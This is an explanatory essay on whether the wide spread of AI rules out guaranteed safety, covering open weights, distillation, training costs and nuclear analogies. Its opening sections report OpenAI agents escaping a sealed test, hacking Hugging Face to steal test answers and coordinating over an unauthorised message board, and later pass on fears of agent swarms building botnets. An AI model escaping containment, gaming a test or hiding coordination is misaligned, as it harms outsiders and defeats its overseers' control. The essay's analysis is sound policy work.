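# The "genie out of the bottle" argument about AI: whether wide spread rules out guaranteed safety and leaves only safer designs

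## What the argument says

The "genie out of the bottle" argument about artificial intelligence (AI) runs roughly as follows. Powerful AI has spread to so many people and organisations, or soon will, that nobody can call it back or guarantee that it will never cause a disaster. The only option left is to choose the least dangerous ways of building it. Some people who accept this conclude that holding AI back has become pointless, while others conclude that it has become more urgent.

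### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 both conclusions had prominent defenders, and both sides pointed to the same event. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its AI models could attack computer systems. (A model is the trained part of an AI system that takes in a request and produces a response.) OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public that July and kept the other, a stronger prototype, for internal research. To measure the most the models could do, the company switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking. It ran the test in a closed environment with no direct access to the internet.

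According to OpenAI's statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), the models got out onto the open internet and identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a likely place to find the answers to the test. They then broke into its systems and took the answers. Nobody had asked them to do this. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its side, while OpenAI's team noticed the odd activity on its own.

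The models were running as agents, autonomous software that carries out tasks in the real world to reach a set goal (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Many agents took part in the attack. Three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days, using a shared message board that nobody had authorised (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

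No one was hurt and the economic damage was small. AI systems from several companies have attacked outsiders in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body whose job is to prevent such threats, accidentally set off an attack while testing a model.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, concluded that every attempt at control, from limits on who may use a model to a pause in research, is "futile", and that policy should turn to defence. By contrast, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the pace at which it makes models more capable, both because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He worried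 that within six to twelve months a swarm of more capable agents with the same bad tendencies could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Schneier is talking about all the other models that he thinks could do the same thing today, while Amodei is talking about models that do not exist yet.

The incident alone is weak evidence that AI has spread too widely to be recalled. The prototype was the main driver of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and it never left OpenAI's hands. The company has since deactivated it, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. Schneier took it to be "almost certainly GPT-6"; OpenAI answered that it had never meant to release the prototype. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue, whom Fatimah quotes,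 had suspected one of the leading laboratories from the start because the attack was so sophisticated, which doesn't fit well with the idea that many models could have done it. Schneier bases his case for spread on other facts. A small Czech company, Aisle, used a cheaper model to reproduce results that Anthropic had treated as too dangerous for general release, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just given away a model, Kimi K3, that he says performs as well as its American competitors. Those are good reasons to think the gap between the leading models and the rest is narrow, but they don't show that a freely available model would have succeeded in this break-in.

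But OpenAI itself expects such attacks to become more common with the "proliferation" of models that are good at hacking. Proliferation here means the spread of an AI capability to more people or organizations through release, theft, copying or independent development.

### Two kinds of genie

Schneier's essay has a genie in its title and another in its text, and they are different creatures.

Grammarist's *The genie is out of the bottle* defines the idiom as something that people have done and cannot undo. The image comes from the *One Thousand and One Nights*, in which a poor fisherman nets a copper jar, opens it, and lets out a jinni who, after four centuries of imprisonment, has sworn to kill whoever frees him. The fisherman asks how such a being ever fitted inside. The jinni shrinks back into the jar to show off, and the fisherman claps the lid on. He opens it again only after the jinni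 swears to help him, which the jinni then does. The release is therefore undone in the idiom's own source, which matters if the proverb is treated as settling the question. The story proves nothing about software, though, and the fisherman had only one jar to deal with, whereas a popular model exists in as many copies as people care to make.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1949) applied the metaphor to learning machines in his essay *The Machine Age*. The New York Times did not print the essay at the time but published an excerpt some six decades later. Wiener warned that any independence people give a machine could let it defy their wishes. In the passage that Vice reprints, he wrote that the genie "will not willingly go back in the bottle" and that people have no reason to expect it to be friendly.

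The genie in the body of Schneier's essay grants wishes in ways that nobody wanted, like the god who let King Midas turn everything he touched to gold, including his food and his daughter. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring this with a "genie coefficient", which is how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. Their examples include an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The Hugging Face incident is a similar case, in which models given the task of doing well on a test did so by stealing the answers.

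Either problem can occur without the other. A single, tightly controlled AI system could still carry out requests in ways its user didn't intend. And if every copy of a widely shared system did exactly what its user meant, some users would still mean harm. The "genie out of the bottle" argument is about technology that can't be taken back once it has spread. Misinterpreted requests matter to the argument as one of the things that can go wrong once many people have the technology.

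### The terms

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Amodei describes them as "vast matrices of billions of numbers" in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). No programmer wrote them, and nobody can reliably tell from inspecting them what the model will do next. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs on servers they control and sell access to the models. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so its developer cannot recall it. Many writers, including Schneier, call such models "open" or "open-source". The *frontier* is the set of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can drop off it without changing, as more capable models appear.

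The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Schneier thinks the public pays too little attention to it. A small, cheap model in a clever harness can match a frontier model, he writes, and the harness also contains many of the controls. A *safeguard* is a measure to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully, such as the filters that OpenAI switched off for its test. A company that runs a model on its own servers owns the harness and so decides which safeguards apply. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine writes the harness too, and can leave the safeguards out. Schneier goes further and claims that an open model cannot have guardrails at all, though it would be more exact to say that nobody can make the user keep them.

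This debate concerns two main kinds of harm from AI. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with AI. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public for fear of misuse, because the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software. *Loss of control* is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. The Hugging Face incident met only part of this definition, because the agents acted against their operators' intentions but people stopped them.

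### The steps

With those words in place, the argument runs as follows.

(1) Powerful AI has spread to many holders, or it will.

(2) Nobody can undo that spread or stop it.

(3) With many holders, nobody can guarantee safety.

(4) Designs of AI differ in how dangerous they are.

(5) So the aim should be the least dangerous designs.

Then it forks:

(6a) Restraint is pointless.

(6b) Restraint matters more than before.

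Steps 1 and 2 each use "or" to join two claims that need different evidence. In step 1, anyone can check "has spread" against the models now in circulation, while "will spread" is a forecast. In step 2, the claim that no one can recall an open-weight model from every machine that holds a copy is close to a plain fact about computer files. The claim that no one could stop companies and governments from building the next, more capable model is about politics and money. It is easy to mistake proof of the claim about files for proof of the claim about politics.

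Step 3 rules out a guarantee of absolute safety, meaning an assurance that no AI system will cause a catastrophe, whoever holds it. One malicious or careless holder is enough to break that assurance, and each new holder adds risk. Yet the July incident suggests that the assurance was already missing before any spread, inside one well-funded company that was paying close attention to the danger. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote afterwards that people in the industry had long expected something of the sort and that the best scientists "still don't know how to prevent it". If she is right, step 3 is true even if steps 1 and 2 are false. That makes step 3 easier to defend, but it also means that restricting AI to a few companies would not by itself make it safe.

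Step 4 looks harmless, and most people in the debate accept it, but some don't accept it for superintelligence, an AI far beyond its makers' understanding or control. The Hindustan Times reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would lead to doom. For someone who believes that, some chatbots may be safer than others, but even the least dangerous superintelligence is not worth choosing, and the only sensible aim is that nobody builds one.

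Step 5 does not follow from the first four steps alone. A person could accept all of them and still focus on something else, such as resilience, meaning society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm, whichever AI system causes it. Step 5 also requires the claim that choosing a safer design does some good even though other holders remain free to choose a worse one.

The argument then forks over restraint. Restraint can mean *withholding*, which limits who can get or use models that already exist, or *slowing*, which paces, pauses or bans the development of models not yet built. The case for 6a is that restraint binds only those who agree to it, so attackers get the technology anyway while careful people go without it. Hugging Face ran into this problem. When its staff wanted help analysing the attack, Schneier writes, limits on cybersecurity work kept them from using the leading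 American models, and they turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. (OpenAI has since given them special access.) The case for 6b starts from the same irreversibility. If nobody can take a model back after its release, the time before release is the last chance to find out what is wrong with it, and extra months then matter more than they would for a product its maker could recall. The two cases are compatible if the first is about withholding and the second about slowing, but the people making them often don't say which they mean.

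### Who accepts which steps

The best-known short version is a line from Amodei's April 2025 essay, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called the technology's progress inexorable, but thought people could change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the way they bring AI into society. This is a forward-looking form of step 2, because it claims that development will continue and has little to do with copies already in circulation. He reached step 3 without mentioning that AI has many holders. His reasons were that developers do not understand how their own models work, so they struggle to rule out harmful behaviour, and that they discover each new trick for getting round a model's filters only by trying it. For steps 4 and 5, he proposed developing interpretability, the science of seeing what goes on inside a model, before models become overwhelmingly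 powerful. He thought it would probably become a reliable tool within five to ten years, but feared that this might be too late.

Even then he did not hold 6a, because he thought a country well ahead could slow down. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China, partly so that democracies could "spend" some of a one- or two-year lead on getting interpretability right. Without such a lead, he expected the two countries to reach powerful AI at about the same time and rivalry to make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

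In his July essay, Schneier accepts steps 1 and 2 in full. He also accepts step 3, again for his own reason: human language always leaves goals underspecified, so a system that grants wishes badly will always be possible. But he does not accept step 5. He argues that attack and defence draw on the same skills, and that no one can build a model with the defender's abilities but without the attacker's. If he is right, step 4 fails in the one field the essay is about, and there is no less dangerous design to choose. He asks for defenders to have the best AI, and for the US government to promise clearly not to ban models that are skilled at hacking. Of the three statements, his position is closest to 6a, but it is conditional. He says that regulation would have to be global, that this "feels like an impossible prospect", and that his advice holds in the absence of an international consensus.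 That is a judgement about governments in 2026, and a more hopeful reader could accept everything else in the essay and reject its conclusion.

He has not always sounded so resigned. Six weeks earlier, in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier (2026) wrote that "we have opened the AI Pandora's box" and must now make the best of it, which in that essay did mean safer designs. He wrote that an AI system can be only two of fast, smart and secure at once, and that the public should pay for open harnesses that get useful things done "without so much power". This closely matches steps 4 and 5. In September he and his co-author wrote that the makers of earlier technologies, from the tractor to the industrial robot, had also sold them as inevitable. They called this an illusion, because laws, unions, courts and public opinion eventually shaped each technology, usually after preventable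 damage. That is hard to reconcile with the July claim that all attempts at control are futile, unless "control" means stopping a technology and not shaping it.

The latest and fullest statement of the argument is Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. Amodei wrote that the question had never been only whether to build AI but also how, and that with "a sizable number of actors" able to build it, the how "matters enormously". This covers step 1 and the move from it to steps 4 and 5. He says that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and testing. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can understand its inner workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He accepts a mild form of step 3, that nobody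 can bring the risk to "precisely zero", but adds that the right choices can make it very small. He also agrees with Schneier that carefully built AI is among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

He has changed his position on speed. Stopping or pausing remains "both infeasible and undesirable" in his view, but he now wants companies to slow down enough to steer, with legislation to hold them to it. That is 6b, with the restraint applied to models not yet built. His refusal to stop rests only in part on step 2. He also thinks that AI's benefits are great, that authoritarian states must not get there first, and that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Any one company can stop itself, but he thinks stopping everyone is infeasible. He also runs a company that sells frontier models,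 so "someone will build it, so it had better be built well" is a comfortable belief for him. That doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to look hard at step 2, on which the belief depends.

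## What has spread and what cannot be recalled

When people say that AI has spread, they may mean published knowledge, the weights of a released model, a fixed capability, or the frontier. A *fixed capability* is a set level of ability, for example at hacking, that gets cheaper to reach each year while the frontier advances. Whether AI is "out", and whether anyone could take it back, depends on which of these they mean.

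### Four things that can spread

Published knowledge cannot be recalled. In 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a public paper that anyone can still read. The leading companies keep newer discoveries to themselves. Even the curves that show how well their models learn to predict text were long among their most sensitive secrets, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. But ideas still spread. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists blog posts, spies and San Francisco house parties among the ways American methods travel. Knowledge alone is not enough to build a model, though, which also takes data, engineers and a great many chips.

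The weights of open-weight models are also public, and the proverb fits them exactly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button". A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse, repair a safeguard, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights gives up those options permanently. A licence doesn't restore them. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese users allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. Developers often keep the training data and code private, however, so someone who downloads a model couldn't rebuild it from scratch.

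All this applies only to weights that have left their developer's hands, which those of OpenAI's prototype never did.

A given capability can spread even when no model file does. If every copy of the first model with some dangerous skill were destroyed, other developers could still train a new model with the same skill, probably for less money, so destroying the copies would do little except delay them. At least one such skill, turning security repairs into attacks, has already spread. When the makers of the Firefox browser repair a security hole, the repaired code is public for a while before the update reaches users, and an attacker who studies it can work out where the hole was. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working one-click attacks on six releases of Firefox,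 for roughly $1,000 each.

The strongest AI models have mostly not spread; they remain on their developers' servers, and the public has never used them. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that include three internal models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November one scores well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released. The frontier itself cannot be recalled, because the term refers to whichever models are strongest at the time. But few organisations have such models, and a government could identify those organisations.

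### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner classifies AI policies by what they target. A policy has a *frontier target* if it concerns the most advanced systems at any given time, and a *fixed-capability target* if it concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The most advanced model costs more to train each year, so few people can build it, and they are easy to spot. But the cost of reaching any set level falls, so a government that wants to police that level has more people to watch every year.

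Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious people by tracking chips, locking up weights and building in safeguards. She imagined a history of the atomic bomb in which the amount of uranium a bomb needs keeps shrinking. Governments could begin by guarding the enrichment plants, but they would end up inspecting anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their rules would become more intrusive and less effective. AI is following this pattern, though nuclear technology did not. Toner thinks it often takes only a couple of years for a task that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a laptop's gaming chip. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware were matching frontier performance within a year or less.

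Export controls on chips can't stop someone from setting up eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who assembles the hundreds of thousands that a frontier training cluster may contain.

Toner confines her argument to misuse. She proposes using the months before a capability spreads to prepare defences, and she doubts that this would work against AI that slips out of human control, which she treats as a frontier problem. But that problem may not stay at the frontier. The skill OpenAI's agents used to get out of their test environment is itself a fixed capability, and cheaper models will presumably have it before long. If those models also share the agents' bad habits, loss of control could become possible in many places at once, even after the leading developers have fixed the problem in their own models.

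### How a capability spreads

Take the ability to write attacks on web browsers, and suppose that one company's closed model gets it first.

A rival can copy some of that ability by *distillation*, which means training its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. The rival doesn't need the stronger model's weights. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that distillation needs far less computing than training from scratch. He thought it could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them.

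Amodei has a commercial interest in this complaint because his company loses business to cheap copies, but the US government has made it too. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal, although the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters cited an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

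ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow the leaders. The article calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind someone else. It includes distilling, adopting methods that the leader has already proved, and buying the same specialised training data more cheaply.

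The rival may then publish its weights, after which anyone with the hardware can use the capability. Kimi K3 is the best-known recent case. Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation company Arena's tests of front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40% less. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, and that the French company Mistral released those of its Large 4 in the same week.

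Other people can also build on released weights. Z.ai made GLM-5.3, the model in the Firefox test, from the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "Scaling post-training is all we did". Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when it practises particular kinds of work. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so any group with enough chips could have tried something similar. When developers decide to publish a model, they are therefore also allowing whatever other people later make from it, which they can't test beforehand.

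A thief who copies a closed model's weights immediately gets the full capability of a frontier model, without the filters that the owner runs around it. But a spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet about it. One more government would then have the capability, but the public would have no more access than before unless the agency's copy also leaked.

Better harnesses let people do more with models they already have, a point Schneier made about small, cheap models. This makes it harder to decide whether to release weights, because a developer can test a model only with the tools of the day, and somebody may write a better tool after release. Toner worries that a new technique could suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking. AISI acknowledges that its tests probably understate open-weight models slightly, because its team did not look for the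 set-up that would get the most out of each one.

### What falling costs do to a fixed capability

Suppose distillation, theft and open release all stopped tomorrow. The capability would still spread, because developers keep finding ways to train the same ability with less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a capability costs $100 million to train today, then after *t* years it costs

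$100 million ÷ 6^*t*

That estimate may overstate the rate. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) reports an older estimate that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or grows about 2.7-fold a year.

| Time since first training | Cost at a sixfold yearly gain | Cost at a 2.7-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 million | $100 million |
| One year | $17 million | $37 million |
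| Two years | $2.8 million | $14 million |
| Three years | $460,000 | $5.1 million |

At the faster rate, the price drops below $1 million after a little over two and a half years, and at the slower rate, after a little over four and a half. That difference of about two years is a long time for anyone preparing defences, but it doesn't affect whether the capability eventually becomes affordable.

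The calculations hold the price of computing constant, so cheaper chips would make the fall in cost steeper. They count only the final training run, leaving out salaries, data and failed attempts. They also assume that newcomers learn the better methods, though companies keep many of them secret.

Another assumption is that the savings work equally well for small and large training runs, but many don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a technique makes a tiny run 1.1 times as efficient and a run a hundred thousand times larger four times as efficient. A group with $460,000 to spend would then save less than the table credits to it, and the bottom rows would overstate the security risk.

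Real models can take less computing to train than the table implies. Epoch AI scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, and estimates how much computing went into training some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 and took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly one-eleventh as many. Less than six months separate the two models, and a sixfold yearly gain would account for a factor of only 2.3 in that time. The rest could come from distillation, other kinds of following, or errors in the estimates, and these figures alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

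### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model whose results an open one matches and counting the time between their releases. The measured lag depends a good deal on which tests they use.

Epoch AI measures general ability with the ECI and hacking ability with a separate version of it, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In July AISI published results from its own hacking tests. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also runs evaluations,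 and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives its result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most recent count, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), calculates how many days open models had taken to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Source | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
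| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Benchmark scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 93 days |

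Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are all in months, but the lowest is probably too low. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analysing 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Part of the difference is probably because developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident.

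The measurements also disagree on the trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI's estimate of the hacking gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, then shrank to four to seven.

Kimi K3 is an example of how an average can hide large differences between skills. Schneier took the model as evidence that anyone could soon have what the American companies have, which was about right for building web pages but wrong for hacking. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested the model together in July, with the American models' safeguards switched off to see the most they could do. In one test, each model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest models achieved the best outcome for an attacker, running any code they like on the victim's machine,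 for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did so for none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That would make sense, because a model that refuses to help with hacking produces few hacking answers for another model to learn from.

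However, Kimi K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence that the model could breach a well-guarded company. It is more worrying for a small business with neglected security, because an attacker can rerun the model until it works.

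Measuring the lag in months is also less informative when the best models improve suddenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warns that the speed at which open models matched February's models doesn't predict how soon they will match the April ones. All these comparisons use closed models that outsiders can test. Open models are further behind what the companies have in-house, by an amount outsiders can hardly measure.

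### What still keeps the frontier scarce

The barrier usually cited is access to chips. In his July statement, Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it can make only a limited number of its own and more computing power produces better models. He also complains of "rampant smuggling", which is presumably one reason the barrier is incomplete.

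But his colleague Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since cast some doubt on how much the size of a training run matters. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, though this estimate too is speculative.

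A developer can move a model a long way up the scale without making it better at predicting text, as Kaplan's figures on *pretraining loss* illustrate. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, yet GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. The extra ability in o1 came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

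If that were the whole story, the frontier would be about as hard to guard as a fixed capability. What rescues the case for scarcity is that somebody has to discover the better algorithms, and discovery takes chips as well. Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

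(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

where the labour can come from people or from AI. Doubling the labour without adding chips speeds progress up by only about 46%. The exponents are one person's guess, and Tadepalli says his main result doesn't depend on them, but the idea behind them is plain enough: a researcher with no chips can't find out which ideas work.

This fits the evidence on distillation. The leader pays for thousands of experiments, and a follower who learns which ones succeeded can skip most of them. A shortage of chips therefore does much more to stop a follower from overtaking the leader than to stop it from staying close behind. So the claim in step 1 that powerful AI has spread is true of what the best models could do several months ago, but not of what they can do now.

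Running a model costs money too, even when the weights are free. According to AISI, one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A lone criminal could afford that, but the cost starts to matter for the kind of swarm that Amodei fears. Ten thousand attempts would cost $460,000 with GLM-5.2, though only about $12,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much weaker at this task.

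Running AI models also takes hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for running them was growing much faster than the capacity to do so. A large model needs far more powerful chips than most home computers have, so an attacker who wanted to run thousands of copies would probably have to rent or hijack computers in data centres, whose owners might notice.

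## Whether the spread of a technology is ever inevitable

The need for chips and the cost of running models slow the spread of AI, but people who say the genie is out of the bottle usually mean that nobody could have prevented the spread and nobody can stop it now. Released weights cannot be recalled. Whether the spread of future models can be prevented is an open question, and the best evidence on it comes from older technologies.

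### What "inevitable" can mean

The word "inevitable" covers three claims that people often confuse. *No uninvention* is the claim that once people know how to make something, they cannot unlearn it. *Eventual development* is the claim that somebody will eventually develop any technology that is possible. *Universal spread* is the claim that once somebody has a technology, everybody who wants it will get it.

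A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example, people still know how to build nuclear weapons, yet most countries have never had one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn with no way to put one back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." His *technological completion conjecture* is the most careful version of the claim that technologies are eventually developed. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them, so long as scientific and technological work does not "effectively cease" (*The Future of Humanity*, 2009). Bostrom reasons that neglecting a line of research only postpones it, because instruments and general understanding keep improving until a tiny effort is enough to develop the neglected technology.

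The condition is about research in general. A ban on AI alone would leave chip-making and mathematics advancing, which would make it easier each year to build AI in violation of the ban.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false even if research never stops. A capability might be physically possible but so hard that no amount of effort reaches it, or it might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do. He adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it in a particular way, or at all, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws in force. The conjecture also includes no dates. Someone could accept it and still think that people can put off a dangerous kind of AI for fifty years, so it is weak support for the claim that restraint is futile.

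### Nuclear weapons

On 21 March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In a later answer he said that as many as 25 countries might have the weapons in the 1970s (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). In 2026 there are nine nuclear powers, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

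Realtime1960s' *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening* records that Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and that his forecast described what might happen without one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban in August 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. So the forecast may have been a good one that governments acted on. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation for the low number of nuclear-armed states.

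Physics is also a large part of the reason nuclear weapons have not spread more widely. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Governments would have tried to keep the method secret, physics students would have worked it out, and the police would have ended up confiscating window glass. Even in his optimistic version, people destroy many cities.

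The skill needed to build nuclear weapons was also an obstacle to their spread. In 1995 *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, challenged the belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of *tacit knowledge* as knowledge that has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be, so documents alone cannot pass it on. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example.

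*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the same pair, recounts the bomb's history. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Some of Europe's best physicists, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original.

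MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers retired without successors, the practical skill would be lost, and building a bomb again would be much like inventing it again. When they wrote, the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. But MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that textbook physics would survive, and they could not rule out that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The claim that a technology cannot be uninvented therefore holds for the physics but only partly for the weapon. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes the idea further and treats disarmament as "unmaking" a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs, which takes slow, deliberate work rather than forgetting.

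None of this is guaranteed to last. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row, and SIPRI describes the whole regime as weakening.

### Encryption

The American government did much worse when it tried to control encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. In the 1990s officials argued that strong encryption would let criminals hide their conversations from law enforcement. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, write that the government restricted exports, proposed that all encryption include a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software.

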